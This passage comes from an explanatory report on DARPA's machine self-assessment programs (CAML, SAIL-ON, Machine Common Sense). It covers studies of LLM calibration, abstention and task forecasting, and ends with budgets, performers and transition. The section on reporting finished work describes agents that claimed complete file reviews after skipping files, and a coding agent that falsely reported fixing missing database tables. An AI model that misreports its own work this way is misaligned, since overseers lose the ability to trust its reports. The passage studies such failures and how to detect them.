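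| Coverage | Whether the system identifies the conditions that affect competence | Over 95% |
| Correctness | Whether it predicts the network's strategy | 90% for a single strategy, 100% for the mix of likely ones |
| Fidelity | Whether performance falls within the forecast range | 80% with a simple summary of conditions, 99% with the full description |
| Reliability | Whether the network meets the operator's requirements | None given |

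Two of CAML's aims seem to conflict, because BAE's forecasts were less accurate, as measured by fidelity, when the company limited them to a summary that a person could easily read. BAE based fidelity on the Brier score. If fidelity is 1 minus that score, a constant forecast of 50 percent would score 75 percent, so 80 percent is only a little better. BAE also produced these results itself, on images from a single simulator. Raytheon BBN and Teledyne, the other two companies with CAML contracts, do not seem to have published comparable figures, and there seems to be no public account of the final demonstrations on military platforms.

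### Do the reports help operators?

Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed tested a simulated robot's confidence reports with 155 people recruited online. Each participant guided the robot across a map, most of it hidden at first, and could drive it or let it drive itself. Falling into a crater ended the task. Participants lost bonus points for failing, for giving up and for each move they made themselves, so they had a reason to rely on the robot when it was likely to do well. Everyone did some tasks with a confidence report beforehand and some without. Some participants got reports that the robot had calculated from 100 simulations, and others got random ones.

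Teams failed significantly less often with calculated reports than with none. Participants also gave up more often when they had a report, so completed tasks rose by less than failures fell. The benefit was probably modest. Conlon and colleagues give an effect size of 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1, but their test statistic implies about 0.15. The test compared calculated reports only with no reports, so it doesn't show how much of the benefit came from accurate information and how much came from people being more careful after a warning of any kind.

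Participants trusted the robot much more when it drove well, but calculated reports did not significantly raise their trust. An accurate report should lower an operator's trust in a robot that is about to fail, so this result does not necessarily mean the reports failed. A better measure is whether people take control when the robot is weak and let it drive when it is strong. The researchers tracked the difference between the number of moves made by the robot and by the person, as a share of all moves, and concluded that reports brought people's reliance closer to the robot's ability.

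The experiment also illustrates how a self-assessment can leave out a fault. Some robots chose half of their actions at random, but the description of the method suggests the simulations used for their reports assumed normal driving. If so, the reports were too optimistic about these robots, for which a warning was most important.

### Self-assessment in unfamiliar conditions

A system's self-assessment may fail under the same conditions as its skill, because both depend on the same experience. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Competency Assessment of Autonomous Agents*, Acharya, Russell and Ahmed (2022) looked for this problem with the ball-pushing arm, which now had 30 seconds to reach the target.

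| Condition | Forecast chance of success | Uncertainty from randomness | Uncertainty from lack of knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.6% | 0.129 bits | 0.376 bits |
| Noisy controls, included in training | 75.2% | 0.286 bits | 0.508 bits |
| States outside the range of training | 84.3% | 0.153 bits | 0.690 bits |

An operator who saw only the forecasts would choose the unfamiliar condition over the noisy one, although the system had less relevant knowledge of it. The paper does not compare the 84.3 percent forecast with the arm's actual success rate, so the forecast may have been right. But an operator could not tell from the number alone that it was less trustworthy than the other two.

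To measure lack of knowledge, the researchers trained several world models and calculated how much their forecasts disagreed. If one model forecasts a 100 percent chance of success and another forecasts zero, their combined forecast is 50 percent, and all the uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge. If both forecast 50 percent, there is no disagreement, and the uncertainty is attributed to chance. Reporting disagreement alongside the forecast would warn the operator about the unfamiliar condition. However, models trained on the same data can agree on a wrong forecast. The researchers' models also disagreed somewhat in ordinary conditions, so someone has to decide how much disagreement should trigger a warning, which involves a trade-off between missed novelties and false alarms.

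Predicting an error can also be easier than avoiding it. A robot can learn that its distance estimates are unreliable for blank walls without knowing how far away the walls are, and it will meet blank walls in many new buildings. The results of Rabiee and colleagues support this argument, but only for familiar causes of failure in new places. Their system often missed causes that looked new.

Checking for surprises during the task, as Conlon and colleagues did, can catch some mistakes in the first report, but only if the robot monitors something the change affects and can still change course. Similarly, learning from failures works for a ground robot that gets stuck and needs help, but not for an aircraft that crashes.

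A more cautious approach is to report the forecast along with the number of past attempts in similar conditions, as the cars in Zhou's example do. An operator who sees an 84 percent forecast with no similar attempts behind it has good reason to doubt it. But the system must first determine which conditions are similar, and a car that cannot sense ice would treat a night drive on an icy road as similar to its successful drives on dry roads.

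## Do large language models know what they can and cannot do?

CAML's researchers had to build simulations, error predictors and monitoring systems before a machine could report how well it would do. An LLM gives such a report in plain language when asked, but it may be wrong. LLMs can often estimate whether their answer to a factual question is right, although later training can distort the estimate. They are much worse at predicting whether they will complete a long task, and their accounts of finished work are often unreliable. In a 2026 test, most agents that had skipped some files in a review either claimed to have read them all or did not mention skipping any.

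These are separate abilities, and researchers test them in different ways. Suppose a programmer asks an LLM to repair a login page:

| Ability | What the LLM might report | How researchers measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Giving a calibrated probability that an answer is right | "I am 80 percent sure the fault is in this file" | Compare the probabilities with the share of right answers |
| Declining to answer when it does not know | "I can't tell without the error log" | Include questions that have no definite answer |
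| Predicting whether a task will succeed | "I have a 60 percent chance of fixing this" | Compare forecasts with the results of real attempts |
| Reporting truthfully what it did | "I changed two files but did not run the tests" | Compare the report with the log of its actions |

An agent can have one of these abilities without the others. For example, one that forecasts badly may still report honestly that it failed.

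### Confidence in an answer

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) studied Anthropic models with up to 52 billion parameters, most of them trained only to predict text. On multiple-choice questions, the probabilities that the largest models gave to the lettered options closely matched how often those options were right. Calibration improved with model size but also depended on the question format. Replacing one option with "none of the above" lowered both accuracy and calibration, and even the largest model chose that option too rarely.

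For open questions, the researchers had a model propose an answer and then asked it whether the answer was true. They took the probability it assigned to "true" as its confidence. Without examples to follow, this probability was usually near 50 percent and poorly calibrated, but with 20 examples it became reasonably calibrated. Showing the model five of its own attempts at the same question also helped, though less for computer code and worked mathematics than for short answers.

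The researchers also trained models to predict whether they knew an answer before giving one. A model answered each trivia question 30 times, and if 20 answers were right, it learned to predict about 67 percent. They then tested the largest model on other kinds of question. The table gives the AUROC for separating questions the model could answer from those it could not:

| Questions | Trained on trivia only | Trained on trivia, arithmetic, story completion and programming |
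|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 86% | 87% |
| Arithmetic | 93% | 99% |
| Programming | 69% | 88% |
| Story completion | 61% | 85% |
| Math word problems | 62% | 75% |

The math word problems were new to the model in both cases. As in CAML, self-assessment transferred to unfamiliar tasks but became less accurate. The model may also have partly learned which questions are hard for anyone. Two models of similar ability but different training data predicted their own knowledge only somewhat better than each other's.

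Most people use models that have had further training, often with reinforcement learning that rewards answers people rate highly. Kadavath and colleagues found that such models looked badly overconfident, but that dividing their scores by 2.5 before softmax converted them to probabilities largely fixed this on three sets of questions. If two answers have scores of 5 and 0, for example, softmax gives the first a probability of 99.3 percent. Dividing the scores first lowers that to 88 percent without changing the order of the answers. The researchers warned that heavier training might do damage that this adjustment could not repair. The adjustment also requires access to the scores, which someone reading a chatbot's reply does not have.

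Models can also underestimate what they know. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) describes a model that correctly named lignite as a brown, fibrous coal but said it did not know the answer when the question began by asking whether it did. After training designed to make the two responses agree, it gave the right answer both times.

### Why models guess

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) try to explain why models produce plausible falsehoods, or hallucinations. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong.

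They argue that the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, tends to produce good calibration. If a model gave too much probability to the statements it favored, lowering that probability would reduce its training error. But a calibrated model can still produce falsehoods. A model that knows nothing about a person's birthday would be perfectly calibrated if it gave all 365 dates the same probability, but any date it produced would almost certainly be wrong.

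Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can learn them only by encountering them. Kalai and colleagues prove a rough lower limit on the resulting errors. If 20 percent of the birthday facts in the training text appear only once, a model should be wrong about at least 20 percent of birthdays after pretraining. The share of facts that appear once is a standard estimate of how much a sample has missed, and it goes back to Alan Turing.

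A model could avoid these errors by answering "I don't know," but most tests don't reward that answer. Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 out of 100 questions. The first answers "I don't know" to the other 40. The second guesses at them and gets 10 right, so it scores 70 to the first model's 60. Kalai and colleagues checked ten popular benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know," while the tenth may give partial credit. They argue that training models to do well on such tests teaches them to bluff.

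They propose to state a confidence threshold *t* in each question and to deduct points for wrong answers:

penalty for a wrong answer = *t* / (1 − *t*)

With a threshold of 75 percent, a wrong answer costs 3 points. (The paper's text gives 2, which does not match its formula.) A model that is 60 percent sure can expect to lose 0.6 points by answering, while one that is 80 percent sure can expect to gain 0.2. Under this rule the honest model still scores 60, but the guesser falls to −20.

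The proposal would remove an obvious incentive to guess. But Kalai and colleagues support their explanation with proofs and a survey of benchmarks. They did not train models under both grading rules and compare them. Developers can also reward admissions of ignorance in their own training, however public benchmarks are scored, so grading is unlikely to be the whole explanation. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points to another cause. The people who rate answers often prefer confident, fluent ones, and training on their ratings passes this preference on to the model.

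### Declining to answer

There is more direct evidence that some later training discourages models from declining to answer. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on more than 35,000 questions that have no definite answer, mixed with others that do. One question asks how much of a drug to give a dog and states the dose per kilogram, but not the dog's weight. Others rest on false premises, ask about things nobody knows, or are math problems from which the researchers deleted necessary facts. A model succeeded if it declined, asked for clarification or pointed out what was missing.

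The models succeeded on nearly every question in a set about well-known unknowns but on almost none in a medical set. Llama models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters did about equally well on average. The researchers tested one family of models after each stage of later training. The first two stages, which used example answers and people's preferences, made the models better at declining most kinds of question, though not those with missing context. The last stage, which rewarded answers that a program could verify as correct, made them worse at declining.

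Reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, showed the same effect. Two of them declined 24 percent less often on average than the ordinary models they were built from. When the researchers let one reason for longer, its accuracy rose but its ability to decline stayed the same or got worse. The reasoning often contained doubts that the final answer left out. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise found that reasoning models register internally that a problem has no solution but do not decline to answer it.

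Standing instructions on when to decline helped both kinds of model, without making them decline many more answerable questions. This suggests the models already had some of this ability but did not use it by default. The models in the study date from 2024 and early 2025, so developers may have made more use of the ability since.

AbstentionBench covers only part of CAML's goal. Nobody can calculate a dose for a dog of unknown weight, so a model that declines to answer is responding to a defect in the question rather than a limit of its own ability. A model could identify every such defect and still be overconfident about questions that an expert could answer.

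### Forecasting success

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models how likely they were to solve each of 1,140 short programming tasks, then had them try. Every model overestimated its success rate, though most were better than chance at telling which tasks they could solve. The researchers switched off step-by-step reasoning so that models couldn't solve a task before making their forecast.

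Each model then chose whether to accept or decline each of nine contracts in turn, earning a dollar for each task it solved and losing a dollar for each one it failed. It could solve half of the tasks, so accepting every contract would earn nothing on average, while accepting only the tasks it could solve would earn an average of 50 cents per contract offered. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half, and its profits rose. It had started declining tasks that looked doubtful, though it was no better at telling which ones it could solve. GPT-4.1 was also shown its failures, but it hardly changed its forecasts or decisions and earned roughly nothing. Inaccurate forecasts caused nearly all the models' bad decisions, which were sensible given those forecasts.

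*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) examined longer work, using 100 programming tasks that each took up to about 15 minutes. One agent did the work, and a separate agent built on the same model predicted the result before the work began, at several points during it, or after inspecting the finished code.

| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
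|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average forecast after inspecting the work | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| AUROC of forecasts before starting | 62% | 53% | 64% |
| AUROC of forecasts after inspecting the work | 58% | 51% | 55% |
| AUROC after searching for bugs | 55% | 57% | 64% |

Assuming a 35 percent chance of success on every task would have been better calibrated than GPT's forecasts. Inspecting the finished work did not help the agents tell successes from failures and may have made them slightly worse at it, perhaps because plausible code raised their confidence. But with only 100 tasks, the differences between the AUROC figures could easily be due to chance. A second opinion from another company's model was not much use either. Before the work began, all three models made the same forecast of success or failure on 87 percent of tasks, and only 13 percent of those shared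 forecasts were right.

The two studies produced conflicting results about how confidence changes during a task. Barkan and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. In the study by Kaddour and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.5's average forecast of success fell from 58 percent a quarter of the way through to 17 percent at the three-quarter mark, below its actual success rate. It fell about as much on tasks that succeeded as on those that failed. The studies used different models, tasks and questions. Barkan and colleagues asked the working model about itself, while Kaddour and colleagues asked an observer to look for signs of confusion, among other things. A forecast that depends so much on the wording of the question is a poor basis for stopping a task early.

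Asking the agent to search for bugs before forecasting reduced the expected calibration error from 42 to 30 points for GPT and from 37 to 24 for Claude, at about twice the cost. But GPT lowered its forecasts by nearly the same amount for good and bad work, so an operator could not use them to find the bad work. A simple statistical correction, which converts raw forecasts into probabilities that fit past results, cut GPT's error to 1 point. It doesn't help an operator find the bad work either, because it leaves the ranking of the tasks unchanged. It also requires a record of results on similar tasks, which CAML's systems were meant to keep.

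CAML's systems based their forecasts on simulated attempts or stored experience, so an engineer could check the calculation. When an LLM reports a 73 percent chance of success, the number may not come from any set of attempts. Its network may also be unable to simulate a long piece of its own work in advance. *Looking Inward* (2024) trained models to predict features of their own responses and found that the predictions failed more often for long responses, which is consistent with this limitation. An LLM could run trial attempts and count its successes, as a CAML system would, but its forecasts would then lose the speed and ease that make them attractive.

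### Reporting finished work

Even without a reliable forecast, an operator can ask an agent afterwards what it did. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) tested whether the answer is true. They asked 12 models to review collections of files, such as a billing service's code or a set of mathematical proofs, and then describe the scope of the review. All the files fit within each model's memory. The researchers counted a file as opened if the log contained even one line found only in that file.

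Agents failed to open every file in 68 percent of 1,140 reviews. A judge model, given the list of unopened files, then classified the reports. The last three columns cover only the incomplete reviews:

| Model | Reviews with every file opened | Report admitted the gap | Report did not mention the gap | Report claimed a complete review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 39% | 41% | 0% | 59% |
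| GLM-5.3 | 40% | 35% | 13% | 52% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47% | 25% | 2% | 74% |
| Grok-4.6 | 18% | 24% | 66% | 10% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25% | 17% | 19% | 64% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41% | 5% | 37% | 58% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 22% | 4% | 40% | 56% |
| All 12 models | 32% | 20% | 28% | 53% |

Across all the models, 80 percent of reports on incomplete reviews were therefore misleading. The researchers had planted faults in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review had read less and, as expected, missed these faults about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened every file. Someone who saw only the reports could not have told the two groups apart.

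Unlike a bad forecast, this failure occurs even though the agent has the relevant facts in the record of its own actions. It does not require an intention to deceive. Nobody told the agents to hide anything, and the researchers made no claim about the agents' motives. Training may contribute to the failure by rewarding work that looks complete, much as tests reward guessing.

False reports are also common in ordinary use. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, examined 435 reports from real programming sessions and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37 percent of them. Some of these claims went beyond the evidence but may have been true, so the share of reports with an outright falsehood is probably lower. In one session, an agent reported that it had fixed a database's missing tables, but its new routine discarded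 every instruction for creating a table. The agent discovered this only after the user saw the same error and complained. In a separate set of cases in which users had challenged a claim, dealing with the problem took an average of 4.3 more user messages and about 13 minutes of the agent's time.

The most promising remedy is to check reports against the log. Yang and colleagues built a detector on GPT-6 Astra that uses a list of common kinds of false claim. It scored 93 percent on a measure that balances missed cases against false alarms, about 13 points more than Astra scored when simply asked to find unfaithful claims. But a detector can confirm only what the log records. A robot's report that a building was empty would be harder to check, because the evidence may be limited to what its camera saw.

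### Does self-knowledge improve with capability?

In 2022, larger models were better calibrated, and newer Claude models were less overconfident and better at telling which short programming tasks they could solve. Developers also report progress in system cards, which describe the tests run on a new model. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a third-party digest, Claude Mythos Preview did better than earlier Claude models on nearly every measure of honesty, and the digest's *Section 4a* lists large reductions in misleading claims about the model's own actions.

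These are a company's results for its own product, and outsiders cannot always tell how a developer got them. In Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026), two Stanford researchers said that GPT-6 Astra's card does not always properly explain its evaluations. Developers also use the cards to disclose their models' faults. Smyth and colleagues quote one card's statement that Claude Opus 5 "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them," and report that OpenAI lists overclaiming success among GPT-5.6's misaligned behaviors.

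Several kinds of test provide evidence that self-knowledge lags behind capability. Barkan and colleagues found no improvement in newer or larger GPT and Llama models, and AbstentionBench found that model size had almost no effect. *The Self-Execution Benchmark* (Ezra, Weizman and Azaria, 2025) asked models to predict features of their own output, such as whether they would refuse a question, and found that more capable models were not consistently better. In the file reviews, GPT-5.6 Sol opened every file nearly twice as often as GPT-5.6 Luna, but when it skipped files, it admitted this about as rarely as Luna did.

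Falling overconfidence can also be misleading, because a model that always forecasts success will look better calibrated as it solves more of its tasks. The overconfidence returns if its operator gives it harder work. Claude's improvement on short tasks was more than this, because it also got better at predicting which ones it would solve. For most other models, the results suggest that self-knowledge depends more on what developers train for than on general ability. The newest models could be better, but none of these independent tests of forecasts or reports included Astra or Claude Opus 5.5.

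Better self-knowledge would also carry a risk. Barkan and colleagues point out that a failed step in a cyberattack can lead to detection, so an attacker would get more use from an agent that knew which steps would fail.

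## Who was paid, how much, and what passed into use?

Private companies paid for most of the language models that have overtaken parts of DARPA's research. DARPA's budget for Machine Common Sense (MCS) was modest, with $13.5 million planned for fiscal year 2019 and $16.8 million requested for 2020. Its total spending on the three programs is unclear. The programs' tests are what outsiders have most clearly used. OpenAI and Meta have both measured their models with tests connected to MCS. It is unclear whether any military service has adopted a system from any of the programs.

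### The budgets

DARPA justifies its budget to Congress in annual books that sort research by how close it is to practical use. *Defense Research Sciences* (2019) lists the Machine Common Sense program under basic research, the category farthest from a finished product. DARPA says this money is for discovering new phenomena and exploring what they could do for defense, so a program can meet the category's requirements without producing anything a military unit could use. *Information & Communications Technology* (2019) covers the next category, applied research, and includes a program on AI that can explain its conclusions, with plans to demonstrate it in data analysis and autonomous systems.

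| Program | Planned for 2019 | Requested for 2020 | Category | Still unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCS | $13.525 million | $16.815 million | Basic research | Actual spending, and all amounts from 2021 on |
| SAIL-ON | Not listed with MCS | Not listed with MCS | Uncertain | All amounts |
| CAML | Not listed with MCS | Not listed with MCS | Uncertain | All amounts |

When DARPA published the book in March 2019, Congress had already passed the 2019 budget, but the 2020 figure was a request that Congress could still change. Neither MCS figure records what DARPA spent, so adding them would not give the cost of the program's first two years. The figures also cover federal fiscal years, which start in October. With a planned start in June 2019, only about four months of MCS research would have fallen in fiscal 2019.

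In the 2020 request, MCS was the sixth largest of 15 efforts in DARPA's math and computer science project, with 7.6 percent of the project's $220.8 million. DARPA planned to use the 2019 money for first models of how infants understand objects, places and agents, and for methods of extracting common sense from the Web. It planned to use the increase for 2020 to develop fuller models, start building the simulated test environments, and run the first tests.

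DARPA did not list SAIL-ON or CAML in that project, though two broader efforts had similar aims. Complex Hybrid Systems had $8.5 million for 2019, and its plans included AI systems that "handle unknown unknowns gracefully." Foundational Artificial Intelligence Science was due to start in 2020 with $16.5 million, partly for a way to quantify AI systems' expected performance and limits. These budgets may have paid for some early work on SAIL-ON and CAML. But they also covered human-machine teams and automated chemistry, so treating either one as a program's budget would be a guess. The plans for Complex Hybrid Systems do not mention unknown unknowns in fiscal 2020, the year SAIL-ON's research began.

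DARPA's project for applied AI research does not include the three programs either. They could still have received applied research money, because DARPA sometimes divides a program between categories and has other projects that could have funded them. For example, DARPA requested $13.0 million for basic research and $16.9 million for applied research in 2020 for Human-Machine Symbiosis, a program on machines that work alongside people.

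### The performers

Contract announcements, university news and the acknowledgments in research papers identify many of the performers. A list drawn from these sources favors teams that published a lot and probably leaves out some that did not.

| Program | Organizations | Role |
|---|---|---|
| MCS | MIT | Models of how agents plan |
| MCS | UC Berkeley; Oregon State University with the University of Utah | Robots that walk, carry and grasp |
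| MCS | Allen Institute for AI and University of Washington; University of Southern California (USC) | Common sense from text and knowledge graphs |
| MCS | CACI, with developmental psychologists | The PIAGET tests |
| SAIL-ON | USC and Purdue University | Test settings for novelty |
| SAIL-ON | SRI International, with UC Irvine and the University of Washington | Detecting novelty and adapting to it |
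| SAIL-ON | Smart Information Flow Technologies; Palo Alto Research Center with Ben-Gurion University; Arizona State University with Tufts University | Agents that adapt |
| SAIL-ON | Navy laboratories and others | The military scenario |
| CAML | SRI International; BAE Systems with MIT; Raytheon BBN; Teledyne | The four company contracts |
| CAML | University of Texas at Austin; probably University of Colorado Boulder | Self-assessment for robots |

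Several organizations worked on more than one program. SRI had a CAML contract and led a SAIL-ON team, and USC worked on both MCS and SAIL-ON. The programs' aims also overlapped. Stephan Mandt, who led UC Irvine's part of SAIL-ON, wanted machine learning systems to detect their own limitations in new environments, a goal that would also have suited CAML.

Contract records alone would not give a complete list of who was paid. DARPA's *Machine Common Sense*, the program's BAA, also allowed cooperative agreements and Other Transactions, a more flexible kind of award outside the usual purchasing rules. Navy laboratories are part of the government and may not need a contract. Two of the Colorado papers on self-assessment acknowledge contract HR001120C0032. HR0011 stands for DARPA's contracting office, 20 for the fiscal year and C for a contract, but the number doesn't identify the main contractor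 or the amount that reached Colorado.

Three awards give an idea of the scale:

| Award | Amount | What is known about it |
|---|---|---|
| SAIL-ON, to USC and Purdue | $1.2 million | An initial amount, with more expected |
| SAIL-ON, to UC Irvine | $1.6 million | Three and a half years of work on a larger team |
| CAML, to a recipient in Arizona | $135,030 | January 2021 to November 2022 |

*Want to Teach An AI Novelty?* (Baker, 2020) describes how USC and Purdue divided their work. Mayank Kejriwal's group at USC's Information Sciences Institute worked on Monopoly and created a digital version of the game. Vaneet Aggarwal and others at Purdue worked on ride-sharing, where a system may have to cope with a blocked road or another country's rules. If the $1.2 million covered the 18-month base phase, the two universities together received about $800,000 a year.

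The UC Irvine grant was to support one postdoctoral researcher and three PhD students, according to Murray's *ICS Researchers Receive $1.6M DARPA Grant to Advance Machine Learning*. It came to about $457,000 a year, which presumably also had to cover some of the professors' time and the university's overhead. The Arizona award is much smaller, about $70,000 a year, which would probably support little more than one student. The Arizona Board of Regents entry does not name a researcher or a main contractor.

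These awards are not a reliable basis for estimating a program's cost. USC and Purdue expected more money, so their figure is not final. Irvine's $1.6 million may be part of a larger award to SRI, in which case adding the two would count it twice. The four company contracts probably made up a much larger share of CAML's budget than the Arizona award did.

### Military use

DARPA calls the handover of its results "transition." This can happen when a military service adopts a system, a later program continues the work, or a company turns it into a product. In a looser sense, open tools and trained people also count, because they let others build on the research.

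SAIL-ON and CAML were both meant to end with military demonstrations. DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational testing office, describes a plan to build SAIL-ON systems and "demonstrate and evaluate them in a selected DoD domain." Navy researchers and others designed the fighter-jet scenario for SAIL-ON's demonstration, and CAML's fourth year was set aside for its own. The public evidence on both is mostly about the plans, and there seems to be no public account of the results.

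DOT&E lists both programs among the projects it describes. Testers need to know under which conditions a system will fail, which explains the interest, but a listing is not evidence that anyone has used the technology. Later Navy work with an adaptive agent in a realistic simulator is better evidence, because it shows that some military researchers continued to work on SAIL-ON's problem. However, they used their own agent, and they worked in a simulator rather than an operational aircraft.

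Even after a successful demonstration, a military service adopting the software would have had to pay engineers to fit it to a particular aircraft or vehicle, test it there and maintain it for years. This work would normally appear in the service's own budget or contracts, although some of it could be classified.

The MCS robots are closer to practical use because their controllers had already worked on physical machines, while most of the SAIL-ON and CAML results came from games and simulations. It is unclear whether any military service has bought a robot that uses the methods, or whether any commercial product uses them. Ride-sharing is the SAIL-ON setting closest to an existing business, but the work on it was an academic project, far from an app in commercial use.

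### Successor programs

DARPA sometimes states in its budget books that one program grew out of another. The 2019 book describes Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception, a program on protecting AI from manipulated data, as expanding on problems encountered in Lifelong Learning Machines. Similarly, a program on safer electronic documents expanded on problems from a program on adaptable software.

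A later program would need a similar statement, or the same people, software or tests, to count as a successor to MCS, SAIL-ON or CAML. A shared subject is not enough. For example, DARPA planned for its Assured Autonomy program to build monitors in 2020 that would detect when a system's surroundings diverge from its training. That is close to the aims of both SAIL-ON and CAML, but Assured Autonomy is not their successor, because it already had a budget in fiscal 2018, before DARPA had announced either of them. It is unclear whether DARPA has opened any program that does count as a successor to the three.

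### The tests

The best evidence of use outside the programs is for the tests. MCS helped pay for two text tests, PIQA and the abductive test. OpenAI reported GPT-3's score on PIQA within a year of the test's publication, and researchers were still using the abductive test in 2026. Meta tested V-JEPA on IntPhys, the first MCS video benchmark.

MCS deserves only part of the credit for the text tests. Money for HellaSwag, one of the best known, came from Communicating with Computers, for which DARPA planned $16.0 million in 2019. OpenAI's report on GPT-4 gives scores for HellaSwag and WinoGrande but not for PIQA, so it is weaker evidence of MCS's influence than the report on GPT-3. A published score also doesn't show how much a company learned from a test, such as whether PIQA revealed a weakness that OpenAI then fixed.

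The software behind the infant tests is public too. It may be more useful than the text benchmarks in the long run, because researchers can use it to generate new scenes once models have mastered or memorized the old ones. Later papers cite the infant benchmarks, which suggests academic interest, but it is unclear how many outside groups have run the PIAGET tests.

SAIL-ON's influence is harder to trace because none of its tests became a standard. Its central problem nevertheless appears in research on language models. For example, the 2026 study of agents in a computer terminal cites HYDRA, which came from the program. The researchers could have thought of their test without SAIL-ON, but they evidently knew of some of its work by the time they wrote the paper.

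### Judging the return

On one reading of this record, the return was low. DARPA wanted AI that the armed forces could rely on, but years after the programs were due to end, it is hard to point to a system in service that came from them. General-purpose language models passed several of the text-based common-sense targets without a component from MCS. On this reading, the Pentagon could have waited and bought better technology from companies.

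The argument is strongest for the text branch of MCS, where commercial models were direct substitutes. It is weaker for the other work, because commercial models still have trouble handling hidden changes and predicting their own success, so waiting would not have solved those problems. The lack of public evidence also tells us little about military use, which agencies often don't publicize. The amounts were small enough that one or two useful results could justify them. If the $16.8 million requested for MCS in 2020 was typical of its years, the whole program cost less than many single aircraft.

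The other reading is that basic research should be judged by the knowledge and trained people it produces, which contract records mostly omit. The four junior researchers at UC Irvine will not appear in any list of fielded systems, even if one of them later designs an important system. Kejriwal, who led USC's work on SAIL-ON, helped set out an agenda for open-world learning in 2024. These benefits often take a decade or more to appear, so it may be too early to measure them.

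This reading is too lenient, because almost any program could pass. Every large research program produces papers and graduates, and many of the same people would have done similar work with other money. The Colorado researchers, for example, had begun to study machine self-confidence before CAML existed. A fairer standard is whether people outside the program used something they would otherwise have lacked. The MCS tests probably meet it, at least in part. The case for SAIL-ON and CAML depends more on ideas and training, so it is harder to check.

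It is also fair to judge SAIL-ON and CAML partly on military results, because DARPA chose to include military demonstrations in both plans and bidders priced their work accordingly. A failed demonstration could still have been useful for research if it had shown why an agent that adapts in Monopoly cannot adapt in an aircraft, but other researchers can learn that only if somebody publishes the result.

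The lack of published scores from the programs' final tests is therefore a problem either way. Commanders and taxpayers would want the scores in order to judge whether the money was well spent. Researchers would want them even more, because a team now testing a language model on changes of rules, goals and events has no public record of how SAIL-ON's best agents performed on the same kinds of change.
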